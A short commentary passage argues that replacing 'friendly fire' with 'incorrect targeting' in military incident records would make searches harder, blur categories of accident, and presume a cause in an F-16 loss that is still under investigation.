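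Parnell has a point about "friendly", but his replacement term, "incorrect targeting", could make records harder to use. An analyst looking for similar accidents will now have to search for it as well as "fratricide" and "friendly fire". In ordinary English, "incorrect targeting" also describes a strike on a school that planners mistook for a military site, but Parnell's definition excludes such strikes. Unless everyone who enters reports follows his definition, the two kinds of accident could end up in the same category.

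The phrase also suggests a cause before investigators have established one. Officials had not identified the other aircraft, explained how it came to target the F-16 or disclosed whether it fired. An incident record could instead list the loss of the F-16 and the involvement of another American aircraft, and leave the cause blank until the investigation is finished.
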